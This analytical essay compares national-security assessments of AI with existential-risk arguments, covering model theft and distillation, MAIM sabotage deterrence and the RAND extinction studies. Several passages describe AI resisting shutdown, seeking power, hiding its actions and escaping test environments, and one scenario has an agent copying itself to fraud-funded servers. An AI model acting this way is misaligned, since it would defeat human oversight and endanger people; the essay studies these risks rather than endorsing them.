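A broader account of the dangers comes from Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Jim Mitre works at RAND, and he asked the senators what the government would do if an AI company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. He listed five problems:

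- Wonder weapons: AGI might suddenly give one state a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves the victim unable to strike back in cyberspace.
- Systemic shifts: AGI might change the balance of power more broadly, for instance by favouring armies that search over armies that hide.
- Empowered nonexperts: AGI might act as a "malicious mentor" and explain to untrained people how to develop dangerous weapons.
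- Artificial entities: AGI might act independently enough to count as an actor on the world stage, and might resist attempts to turn it off.
- Instability: the race to build AGI might start a conflict, partly because governments misjudge how close their rivals are.

Of the five problems, only wonder weapons and systemic shifts concern gaining an advantage over a rival. Empowered nonexperts are a misuse problem, and artificial entities are a loss-of-control problem. According to SMA's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a later talk, Mitre warned that progress on one problem may undermine progress on others. For example, a government that hurries to build a wonder weapon first has less time to check that it can control the system. Officials who treat AI as a national security matter still have to decide which of the five problems to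 put first.

Mitre's testimony also contains a good objection to the argument from decisive advantage. He told the senators that adopting a military technology well has historically mattered more than inventing it first. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but Japan and the United States made it the main weapon of the Pacific war. A RAND paper on resilience makes the related point that a country that loses the initial AI race could still pull ahead later if it copes better with the disruption AI causes.

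A supporter can reply that some AI weapons would need little preparation before use. A navy has to build ships and train crews before it can use aircraft carriers, whereas a state could launch a new kind of cyberattack as soon as the software worked. But even a cyberattack that disabled every computer network in a country might leave its nuclear missile submarines able to retaliate. The attacker would have to neutralize those as well, and no public evidence shows that AI can do so. The argument therefore gives governments a good reason to care about falling behind, but it doesn't show that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that expecting an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race.

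### Theft

The argument from theft is more practical:

1. A frontier model costs a great deal to develop and much less to copy.
2. Rival states, or companies based in them, are trying to copy American models.
3. Private companies can't hold off a determined foreign intelligence service by themselves.

Therefore, governments should help protect AI companies.

Several former officials made this case to the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026. Frank Cilluffo, who worked on homeland security under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said that counterintelligence had fallen far behind because counterterrorism had drawn resources away from it. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that the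 White House has told security agencies to help protect American AI, but has not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI like the one it has for quantum technology.

The witnesses gave an informed view of the danger, but the coverage of the hearing describes no new case of spying. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes an older case, in which American prosecutors in 2024 charged a former Google engineer with taking the company's AI secrets and passing them to two firms in China.

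Someone can copy a model by stealing its weights or by distilling it, and the two methods require different defences. The weights are the billions of numbers that a model learns during training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Distillation means training another model on the original model's answers.

| | Stealing the weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the copier gets | The model itself | Answers for training a different model |
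| Access needed | The company's internal systems, through hacking or an insider | Ordinary accounts, often under false names |
| Quality of the copy | Identical to the original | Usually weaker, and best at whatever the copier asked about |
| What else the copier needs | Chips to run the model | Chips, engineers and a model to train |
| Main defence | Computer security and staff vetting | Spotting suspicious accounts and limiting what the model reveals |

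Distillation can be hard to spot. Just Security reports a campaign that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer might reach. Anthropic could recognise the campaign only by finding what the accounts had in common.

On 8 September, the NSA (2026) announced a joint advisory with the FBI and CISA on distillation. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They accused Moonshot AI of using 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train its Kimi models. They said DeepSeek had used four versions of Claude, five of ChatGPT, two of Gemini and one of Grok. The Chinese embassy had called a similar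 accusation from the White House in April "pure slander", PC Gamer reports.

Critics can object that the dispute over distillation is mainly commercial. Developers routinely distil models for legitimate purposes, as the agencies acknowledge, and CyberScoop notes that American AI companies face lawsuits for allegedly training on other people's work without permission. It is also hard to measure how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation and how much from its own engineers. In the White House's April memo, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign developers who rely on distillation should have little confidence in the reliability of their models. If he is right, the copies are less dangerous than the agencies suggest.

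A distilled copy, meaning a model trained on another model's outputs, can be dangerous even if it isn't very reliable. A model that learned to find software flaws from Claude could still help hackers if it failed half the time, and its owner would not have to keep Anthropic's safeguards. Stolen weights are more serious because they give the thief all the model's abilities at once. The security argument is therefore strongest for stolen weights, but the agencies' detailed public evidence is about distillation. This judgement could change considerably if counterintelligence files show that a foreign intelligence service has already stolen a leading model's weights.

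The theft argument also weakens the argument from decisive advantage. If rivals can copy a model within months, the country that built it doesn't stay ahead for long. Aschenbrenner recognised this and wanted AI companies to tighten their security drastically. The government has so far promised less. In the April memo, it offered to share information about distillation with companies and help them coordinate their defences, an offer that commentators at Lawfare called underwhelming.

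### Surprise

Governments fear strategic surprise, a rival's unforeseen advance that changes the balance of power before they can respond. Applied to AI, the argument is:

1. A rival could make an advance in AI that shifts the balance of power within months.
2. The rival would have good reasons to hide it.
3. Governments need time to prepare a response, and intelligence agencies can give them that time by discovering what rivals are hiding.

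Therefore, intelligence agencies should watch foreign AI programmes and warn of major advances early.

People can accept this argument without believing that AGI is close. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) says that national security leaders need to be ready to adapt their plans whether they are bullish or bearish about AI. A government can reasonably pay for warning of an unlikely event if it would be bad enough, much as a homeowner pays for fire insurance.

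The main difficulty is knowing what to look for. Analysts can count chips and estimate a data centre's electricity use, but a better training method may exist only in the notes of a few researchers. A false warning can also do harm. Mitre pointed out that beliefs about AGI could become as important as the technology, because a government might act on a mistaken belief that its rival is about to win. In the late 1950s, many American officials and politicians similarly feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The United States expanded its own missile force, and satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had only a few long-range missiles.

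Better intelligence corrected that mistake, so supporters can fairly reply that poor information about foreign AI is a reason to collect more information and to state how uncertain it is. The need for intelligence may be greatest before anyone has built AGI, when governments can't tell who is close. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers, considers whether this ambiguous period is more dangerous than the race that might follow.

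Congress has started to respond through its annual intelligence authorization bills, which approve the agencies' spending and set rules for them. The Senate committee approved its bill for fiscal 2027 in May 2026 by 14 votes to 3. The House committee approved its own on 20 July, and the Senate committee sent its bill to the full Senate on 5 August. At that point, both chambers still had to agree on a single text for the president to sign, so the final requirements may differ from the committees' versions.

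The Senate Intelligence Committee reasons that one bad AI export decision could weaken American military and intelligence advantages for years. One of the eleven AI sections in its bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), would require the Director of National Intelligence to assess the risks of exporting AI technology at least 90 days before the Commerce Department grants a licence. The committee's accompanying instructions apply this to advanced chips, the machines that make them and the weights of American models. They also ask for an assessment before the United States joins an AI agreement with a foreign government. Officials would have to consider whether the recipient might pass the technology on, especially to China.

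These assessments would be warnings about what a rival might gain from an American decision, but none of the eleven sections requires the agencies to warn of a rival's own progress in AI. By contrast, another part of the bill would create a task force to warn of a Chinese attack on Taiwan. The bill has a classified annex, which could contain instructions on foreign AI that the public text lacks.

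The Senate bill would also fund research into how the agencies' own use of AI might accidentally escalate a conflict, and would write the analytic standards of Directive 203 into law. The House Intelligence Committee focuses more on AI use and counterintelligence. Its bill would give the agencies much more money to use frontier models, appoint a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, and strengthen the requirements for sharing information about AI threats and safety.

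### State capacity

The fourth argument concerns what governments can do that companies can't:

1. Judging some dangers of AI requires secret knowledge, such as how nuclear weapons work.
2. Responding to some of them requires powers that only governments have, such as breaking into foreign computers or declaring an emergency.
3. AI companies lack both the knowledge and the powers.

Therefore, governments must help assess and manage the most dangerous AI systems.

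One argument is that governments have knowledge and legal powers that AI companies lack. A company's staff can't judge whether its model gives good advice on designing a nuclear warhead, because the correct answers are classified, but government weapons scientists can. In 2025 Anthropic worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration on a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. A company that discovers foreign hackers in its systems can shut them out, but American law generally forbids it from hacking them in return. The argument is weaker for biology, since much of the relevant knowledge is in published research and many of the experts work at universities.

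Governments have serious gaps of their own, because the companies hold the leading models and employ many of the people who understand them best. Cilluffo told the House committee that the question now is "who holds the keys", and that the answer will not be government alone.

The intelligence agencies' powers are also mostly for use against foreigners, and the Senate bill would narrow their role further. It would limit the legal definition of national intelligence to foreign threats and restrict the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office to matters with a foreign connection. Senator Tom Cotton and four colleagues support these changes because they believe the agencies strayed into domestic affairs under President Biden. Their concern about Americans' privacy is legitimate, but an American company's AI system that escapes control on its own is not a foreign threat. Intelligence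 agencies might therefore have the least authority over this danger, which is also the least like their usual work. Civilian bodies such as CISA could still respond.

Supporters can answer that government and industry should work together because each has part of what is needed. The Senate bill would start a three-year pilot in which the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center shares intelligence with frontier AI developers. It would also require the centre to offer outside researchers a test bed for examining models before release. The Senate Intelligence Committee favours giving leading AI companies and researchers quicker security clearances or one-time access to particular secrets. It says it has repeatedly heard that the government does too little to engage them on counterintelligence.

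The state capacity argument relies least on predictions about AGI. It supports government testing and information-sharing even if no country ever gains a decisive advantage. But it is no reason to take over AI companies or keep all their research secret.

### Deterrence by sabotage

If a lead in AI could be decisive, a state that is behind has a reason to stop the leader by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this danger into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which either superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

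If an American project seemed close to superintelligence, China might fear that the United States would use it to dominate other countries or would lose control of it. China would then threaten to sabotage the project, and the United States would hold back because it took the threat seriously. The same would apply in reverse to a Chinese project. The possible actions escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centres and finally missile strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues think data centres are easy enough to sabotage that the United States and China are already in roughly this position.

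Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that has already happened. Under MAIM, a state has to act on an estimate of what a rival's project will do. In a simple model, sabotage is worthwhile on average if

s × q × L > C

where q is the probability that the project would otherwise give the rival dominance, s is the chance that sabotage stops it, L is the loss from being dominated and C is the cost of the sabotage, including any retaliation. With invented figures of s = 50 percent, L = 100 and C = 5, sabotage is worthwhile if q is above 10 percent.

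If leaders think domination would be ten times worse, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Any chance above that would justify an attack in this model, even though an American analyst would call a 1 percent chance "remote". This helps explain why MIRI's *Refining MAIM* describes the calculation behind such deterrence as volatile. MIRI, a research institute that worries about smarter-than-human AI, also argues that states have no clear red line to monitor and doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress.

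*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) makes the criticism about monitoring at greater length. A state that can't see how far its rival has got may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford is also sceptical of the plan.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) is more sympathetic and treats deterrence as a promising alternative to a race, but it argues that sabotage could lead to war and would probably slow AI progress without stopping it for good. Deterrence could also become less stable as companies improve their security. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, a state could enforce its threat only with missiles.

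In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend MAIM by arguing that no superpower would stand by while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that the temptation to sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, so governments would do better to manage it with stabilising measures. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks rejecting MAIM would remove the danger. It is less persuasive as a defence of MAIM itself, because the two sides would still need to agree on which projects count as threats and be able to recognise them.

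Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the incentive for sabotage. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurances and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller also want a more resilient AI ecosystem, drawing on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In the model above, resilience reduces the loss, L. If L fell from 100 to 20, sabotage would be worthwhile only if a state thought its rival was more than 50 percent likely to succeed.

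### Is AI like a nuclear weapon?

MAIM draws on nuclear strategy, and CIA Director John Ratcliffe's phrase "digital nuclear weapons" suggests the same comparison. Nuclear policy is a useful guide to AI only to the extent that the two technologies are similar in ways that affect how they can be controlled.

Nuclear programmes are easier to detect than advanced AI projects. They need distinctive plants to produce their fuel, and an underground test produces seismic waves. The Senate committee reports that a seismic station in Kazakhstan picked up a Chinese nuclear test on 22 June 2020, although it also says that China and Russia have tried to hide their tests. No comparable sensor can detect that a rival has finished training a powerful model. Satellites can photograph a large data centre, but the building looks much the same whether its computers are training a frontier model or storing videos.

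Private ownership is a bigger difference between AI and nuclear weapons. Governments built the first nuclear weapons and have kept control of them ever since. In the United States, private companies build frontier AI, choose which models to train and sell access to the public. This makes deterrence harder, because a president can promise nuclear restraint by giving an order, but might need new laws to promise the same for several companies. A rival might also mistake a company's commercial project for a government bid for dominance.

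Inspectors can often distinguish civilian from military uses of nuclear technology by how far the uranium is enriched, but AI has no such dividing line. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 3 to 5 percent, while weapons typically use uranium enriched to about 90 percent. An AI model that finds flaws in a hospital's software so that engineers can fix them can find the same flaws for a criminal. Sabotage would also do more damage to civilians, since the data centre that trains a military model may run systems for banks and hospitals too.

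Advanced AI differs from nuclear weapons most in how easily it can be copied. Someone who steals a model's weights can duplicate them almost for free. Soviet spies obtained detailed information about the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb in 1949 closely followed its design. But the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and produce its own plutonium, and each further bomb needed more.

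Hendrycks and colleagues find a closer parallel between advanced chips and fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb. Both are hard to make, and governments can try to track them. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, told the House committee in July that chips give America "a large structural advantage", and criticised the Trump administration for easing limits on exports to China. But companies sell advanced chips in very large numbers for ordinary business, while governments guard plutonium closely. Export controls can make it harder for a rival to train new models or run many copies of one, but they can't remove a model that people have already downloaded.

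## How do intelligence assessments differ from existential-risk arguments?

Officials who compare AI with nuclear weapons mostly worry about which country will have it. The philosophers who write about existential risk began by asking how much humanity would lose if its history ended early. They turned to AI because they thought it was one of the most likely causes.

### The existential-risk argument

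The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made the best-known existential-risk argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). The paper uses the wider definition of existential risk, which covers a permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. It borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99 percent war. Parfit thought the step from 99 to 100 percent was much worse, because Earth could remain habitable for another billion years and only extinction would deprive humanity of all that time.

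Bostrom then estimates the size of the loss. His most cautious figure assumes that Earth could support a billion people at a time for a billion years. If each person lives about a century, the number of future lives is:

1 billion years × 1 billion people ÷ 100 years = 10,000,000,000,000,000 lives

Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would therefore save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom concludes that anyone who acts out of impersonal concern for humankind should usually put reducing existential risk first. He calls this rule of thumb "maxipok", short for maximizing the probability of an OK outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe.

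The calculation assumes that two lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a future life is worth as much as a present one, even if the person might never exist. Bostrom presents these as simplifying assumptions, and many people reject them. The political scientist Joseph Nye objected to a "dictatorship of future generations over the present one". Counting only people alive today makes the loss from extinction far smaller, though still eight billion lives.

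Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020) relies less on enormous numbers. Ord, also an Oxford philosopher, argues that people have reasons to prevent an existential catastrophe whether they care most about people alive now, their descendants or the earlier generations whose work they inherited. He estimated the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, including one in ten from AI with goals that conflict with ours, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in a thousand from nuclear war. He warned that any of these figures could easily be three times too high or too low.

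Ord's low figure for nuclear war is his estimate of the chance that nuclear war will permanently ruin humanity's prospects, which is much smaller than the chance of a nuclear war. Intelligence agencies ask a different question, so an agency could rank nuclear weapons well above AI in its list of threats without contradicting him.

Joe Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, explained in more detail how AI might cause such a catastrophe. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) starts from the observation that money, computing power and freedom from interference are useful for almost any goal. An AI system with slightly wrong goals might therefore try to gain power and resist correction, even if nobody designed it to and it had no hostility towards people. Carlsmith divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070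 and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Step | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands how power works and outperforms the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
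| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six probabilities gives about 5 percent, so the whole sequence is unlikely even though he considered four of the six steps more likely than not. Intelligence analysts should do the same multiplication for a terrorist plot with several stages. Splitting an argument into many steps can underestimate the total, however, if someone cautiously sets each probability a little too low.

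Carlsmith has since become more worried. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to above 10 percent. A year later, in *Predictable updating about AI risk*, he argued that people who expect to be frightened once they see very capable AI should already take that into account. In November 2025 he announced that he was joining Anthropic, and wrote that the technology Anthropic and similar companies were building had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. Working there could bias him in either direction.

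Reviewers of Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report disagreed about the probability of catastrophe. The philosopher David Thorstad put it at 0.00002 percent, and Nate Soares of MIRI put it above 77 percent. Both had read the same argument, so the argument alone can't determine the probability.

### Six points of comparison

The table describes the usual practice on each side. Individual analysts and philosophers often depart from it.

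| | Intelligence assessments | Existential-risk arguments |
|---|---|---|
| What is protected | A state, its citizens and its allies | Humanity, including people not yet born |
| Source of harm | Mostly hostile governments and groups | Anything that could end or permanently cripple humanity, including AI that nobody directed |
| Period | Usually the next year or few years | Decades or a century, with effects on all later generations |
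| Evidence accepted | Secret reports, past incidents and technical tests | Theoretical arguments, trends, experiments and expert opinion |
| Small probabilities | Called "remote", and often left out | Multiplied by the size of the loss |
| Preferred remedy | Warn, disrupt, deter and defend | Make AI safe before building it, or don't build it yet |

A government that protects only its own citizens tends to spend too little on preventing global disasters. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017), the Oxford centre that Bostrom founded, made this point about disaster prevention in general, calling it a global public good. If the United States paid for a measure that made human extinction less likely, its citizens would bear the whole cost but make up only about 4 percent of the living people who benefited.

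The two sides also define a large disaster differently. According to *Extinction of the human species*, one common threshold for a global catastrophe is 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another is the death of a tenth of the world's population, roughly 800 million people. An attack that killed 100,000 people would be by far the worst terrorist attack in history but would fall well below either threshold.

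A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year amounts to about 9.5 percent over a century. An agency that looks one year ahead could correctly call that risk remote every year and leave it out of its assessments.

The difference in time horizon matters less if very powerful AI is close. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported in November that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* expected AI to surpass people at everything in about five years unless something changed, and thought that extinction or complete loss of human power could be more likely than not. If these forecasts are right, the existential-risk argument concerns the years covered by the next few annual assessments. But they are opinions, and experts have often predicted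 AI advances too early or too late.

The sharpest dispute is about evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that their critics had no standard argument or single text that they could answer. The three founded Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work with AI, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. An online commenter objected to their insistence that only empirical evidence should count.

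An analyst could not give a minister a threat judgement that no event could contradict. Warnings of an AI takeover sometimes have that fault, because the people giving them can explain a well-behaved system as one that is waiting for its chance. But several parts of Carlsmith's version can be tested. Companies now have strong incentives to build AI that plans and acts on its own, as he predicted, and experiments can show whether such systems resist correction. Nobody can test in advance whether people would permanently lose power, and direct evidence of that would come too late to use.

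### A 1 percent chance of killing everyone

Suppose an agency has to compare two dangers. It gives a 1 percent chance that AI will kill all 8 billion people, and a 10 percent chance that terrorists using AI will kill 100,000. The expected toll is the probability multiplied by the number of deaths:

- Extinction: 0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000
- Terrorist attack: 0.10 × 100,000 = 10,000

The agency may lead its annual assessment with the attack, even though the expected death toll from extinction is 8,000 times as large without counting future generations.

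Neither the timing of the risks nor a concern only for the agency's own country explains that choice. If the 1 percent chance of extinction applied to the next century and the risk of the attack to the coming year, extinction would still have an expected toll of about 800,000 for the year, 80 times that of the attack. If the agency counted only deaths in the United States, which has about 340 million people, extinction would have an expected toll of 3.4 million, 340 times that of the attack even if all the attack's victims were American.

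The quality of the evidence is a better reason. The agency might base its 10 percent on intercepted messages, known purchases and the group's past attempts. The 1 percent is somebody's judgement about an event with no precedent, and other informed people would give very different figures. The expected tolls are equal when the chance of extinction is:

10,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.000125 percent, or 1 in 800,000

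Thorstad's estimate is below this level and gives an expected toll of 1,600, so the attack would rank first. Soares's estimate gives an expected toll of more than 6 billion, which would put AI first. If an agency ranked threats this way, the order would depend on which expert it chose.

Ranking threats by expected deaths would also be easy to manipulate. Anyone who wanted attention could describe a disaster that would kill everyone and claim it had a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening. With an expected toll of 80,000, the disaster would rank above the terrorist threat, and officials would find it very hard to show that the true chance was lower. Analysts can't protect ministers from this if they treat every probability as equally well supported.

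Agencies can also point out that ministers read an annual assessment to decide what to do this year, and that a timely warning can stop a terrorist attack. This defence works only if the agency can do almost nothing about extinction risk, or if another part of government is responsible for it. Suppose a warning halves the chance of an attack, which saves 5,000 lives on average. The agency would save as many, on average, by lowering the 1 percent extinction risk by one part in 16,000.

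Existential-risk writers reply that being unable to measure a danger doesn't make it small. Bostrom compares it to a cave that may contain a lion, which is unsafe to enter until someone has checked, even if it turns out to be empty. He also points out that a reassuring analysis may be wrong, and that this possibility can matter more than the analysis. For example, suppose experts calculate that a disaster has a one in a billion chance. If there is a one in a thousand chance that they made a serious mistake, and a one in a hundred chance of disaster if they did, the overall chance is about one in 100,000. That is 10,000 times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

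People who argue that AI poses an existential risk can also point out that governments already act on small probabilities. After the attacks of September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney feared that Pakistani scientists might help al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon. Sanger and Volz recall the resulting "1 percent doctrine", under which the government had to act even on a remote risk because the consequences would be so terrible. They compare it with Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance of mass extinction from AI. But critics think the same reasoning helped lead the United States into Iraq over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have, so acting on a 1 percent risk makes sense only if the action doesn't create a bigger risk.

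A government does not have to value distant generations to care about existential risk. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts only a country's present citizens, already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Cutting an extinction risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 340,000 American lives on average. US agencies typically value a life saved by a new regulation at $10 million or more, so such a cut would be worth at least $3.4 trillion, though it is hard to know which measures would achieve it.

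Agencies therefore have good reasons to lead with the attack but weaker reasons to omit extinction. Under the official rules, an analyst can call an event "remote" and add that confidence in the estimate is low. Agencies could use a short paragraph in that form to tell ministers about the larger danger without presenting a guess as intelligence.

### RAND's assessment of six catastrophes

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, Congress asked for a study combining the two approaches. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes for the Department of Homeland Security. It reviewed published research and used no classified material.

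For each danger, they considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. An AI system that took power without killing anyone could therefore count as a catastrophe. This approach is closer to Bostrom's and Ord's view than to the Act's definition of existential risk.

Willis and colleagues compared disasters by describing how each might unfold and judging how good the evidence was, rather than basing the comparison on probabilities. Geologists have found traces of 47 supereruptions, so scientists can estimate that one happens about every 15,000 years. AI has no such record, and the team called the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain", meaning that experts can't agree on which model of the future to use. They treated a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers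 as a guide to opinion in the field. The median answer from 559 respondents was a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for instance by causing human extinction.

Their main finding was that AI would mostly amplify existing dangers, including nuclear war, pandemics and failures of critical infrastructure. Ken Klippenstein reads the American intelligence agencies as taking the same view. They considered a machine takeover separately and found "no compelling evidence" that one could happen within thirty years. They thought the likelihood over a century was unknowable.

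A lack of compelling evidence that something will happen is different from evidence that it is unlikely. Willis and colleagues make nearly the same point elsewhere in their report, warning readers not to mistake low confidence for low probability. A busy official could easily take too much reassurance from their wording on takeover. That wording also predates the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, although escaping from a test falls far short of taking over the world.

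RAND researchers offered ways to prevent an AI catastrophe, including safer systems, human oversight of important decisions and a pause in development until safety protocols exist. They wrote "not applicable" under response and recovery because nobody knew what form the disaster would take. Within a year, however, their colleagues had run the Robot Insurgency exercise, in which officials had to respond to AI agents spreading out of control.

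### Could AI kill everyone?

The second RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked the much narrower question of whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the three researchers, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, ignored disasters that would leave survivors.

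The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then tried to disprove it with three scenarios. This was a scenario analysis with no teams of players, although The Sociable called it a war game.

The team thought some people would probably survive the explosions, fallout and resulting cold even if AI fired all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads. There are too few warheads to contaminate all of the world's farmland. The team's conclusion agrees with Ord's low figure for nuclear war.

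Disease was more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone it reached, and that AI could help spread it quickly around the world. The AI would still have to find and kill the communities that isolated themselves.

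In the climate scenario, ordinary global warming would not be enough to cause human extinction, since people could move towards the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and remain in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The team calculated that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The world makes more plastic than that each year, but someone would have to produce the gases without other countries noticing and stopping them.

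According to Scientific American, the researchers concluded that AI would need four things to succeed in any of the scenarios:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going after the people who maintained it had died

They thought none of the scenarios could happen by accident and all would be extremely hard to carry out. But they could not rule out extinction by disease or industrial gases, so their original hypothesis was not fully supported. Vermeer wrote that someone might plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

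The list is useful to intelligence analysts because it gives them specific things to watch for. An agency could look for unexplained production of powerful greenhouse gases without having any opinion about superintelligence. Vermeer also recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on those gases, better pandemic monitoring and more AI safety research, all of which would be worth having even if AI never became a threat.

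The study considers only extinction. This leaves out most of what Carlsmith fears, since people could permanently lose power to AI and still be alive. Its three scenarios also all involve dangers that humans already understand. Existential-risk writers would object that a system much more intelligent than its designers might find a method that isn't on the list. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* is one such response, and a reader complained beneath it that the critics should have given a concrete example. The critics can reply that a weak chess player can be sure of losing to a champion without knowing which moves will beat them. But chess has fixed rules that favour the better player, whereas a planner in the physical world needs factories, materials and time, however intelligent it is.

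Vermeer also rejects shutting down AI development, arguing that a shutdown makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits. That is too strong, because someone could care a great deal about the benefits and still be willing to wait ten years for them. Delay does cause harm, including deaths from diseases that AI might have helped to cure, and his argument would be better if he compared that harm with the risk.

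### One escaped AI system, two analyses

Suppose an AI agent copies itself from a company's test computers to rented servers in four countries, and pays for the servers with money from online fraud. Nobody has been hurt, but the number of copies is unknown. This would be more serious than anything that happened in 2026, but much less serious than the scenario in RAND's exercise.

An intelligence analyst would first ask whether a person or a foreign state was behind the AI copies. The analyst would then choose a question with a deadline, such as whether the copies will cut off electricity or water to a city within three months, and use payment records, server logs and the developer's own tests to help answer it. The analyst might call such an attack "very unlikely", with low confidence, and list the signs that would change the estimate, such as the copies probing power companies or hiring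 people.

Officials would try to shut down the servers and protect whatever the agent might attack next. Smith and colleagues found that players in RAND's exercise prioritized fast analysis of AI and cyber incidents, stronger critical infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis. For the longer term, Somani and colleagues recommend that developers build security into their systems from the start.

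An existential-risk analyst would ask whether people could still regain control. Of the abilities on Vermeer's list, the agent has shown at most that it can hide and perhaps use people. It has no known goal of causing extinction, controls no weapons or factories, and depends on humans to keep its servers running. The analyst should therefore agree that this agent is very unlikely to kill everyone.

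The escape would still change the analyst's view of future systems. If it convinced an analyst who accepts all of Carlsmith's original figures that AI systems in use were certain to seek power on a very damaging scale, the probability of that step would rise from 65 to 100 percent, and the total from about 5 to about 8 percent. A more cautious analyst would raise the estimate less, because this agent caused far less than $1 trillion in damage and may have been copying itself for an ordinary reason, such as a badly written instruction.

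Both analysts would want the copies found, the records kept and other governments told. Once the last copy was gone, the intelligence analyst could close the case or keep watching for the same agent. The existential-risk analyst would worry more about the company's next model, which might have the same fault and be harder to stop. That analyst might want the company to halt its training until someone had found the cause.

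Intelligence assessments and existential-risk arguments would differ even more if the copies did no damage and offered useful services, and businesses came to depend on them too heavily to switch them off. An intelligence agency would find no attack and perhaps no victim. Bostrom's category of "flawed realization" covers futures like this one, in which humanity survives and its technology flourishes, but something has gone permanently wrong.

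### Disagreements about facts and about values

One way to tell a disagreement about facts from one about values is to ask whether it would remain if both sides accepted the same probabilities. A 10 percent chance of extinction within a decade means an expected 800 million deaths among people alive today. Even an official who cares nothing for future generations would have ample reason to act on that figure, so one who refused would probably be disputing the figure itself, which is a disagreement about facts.

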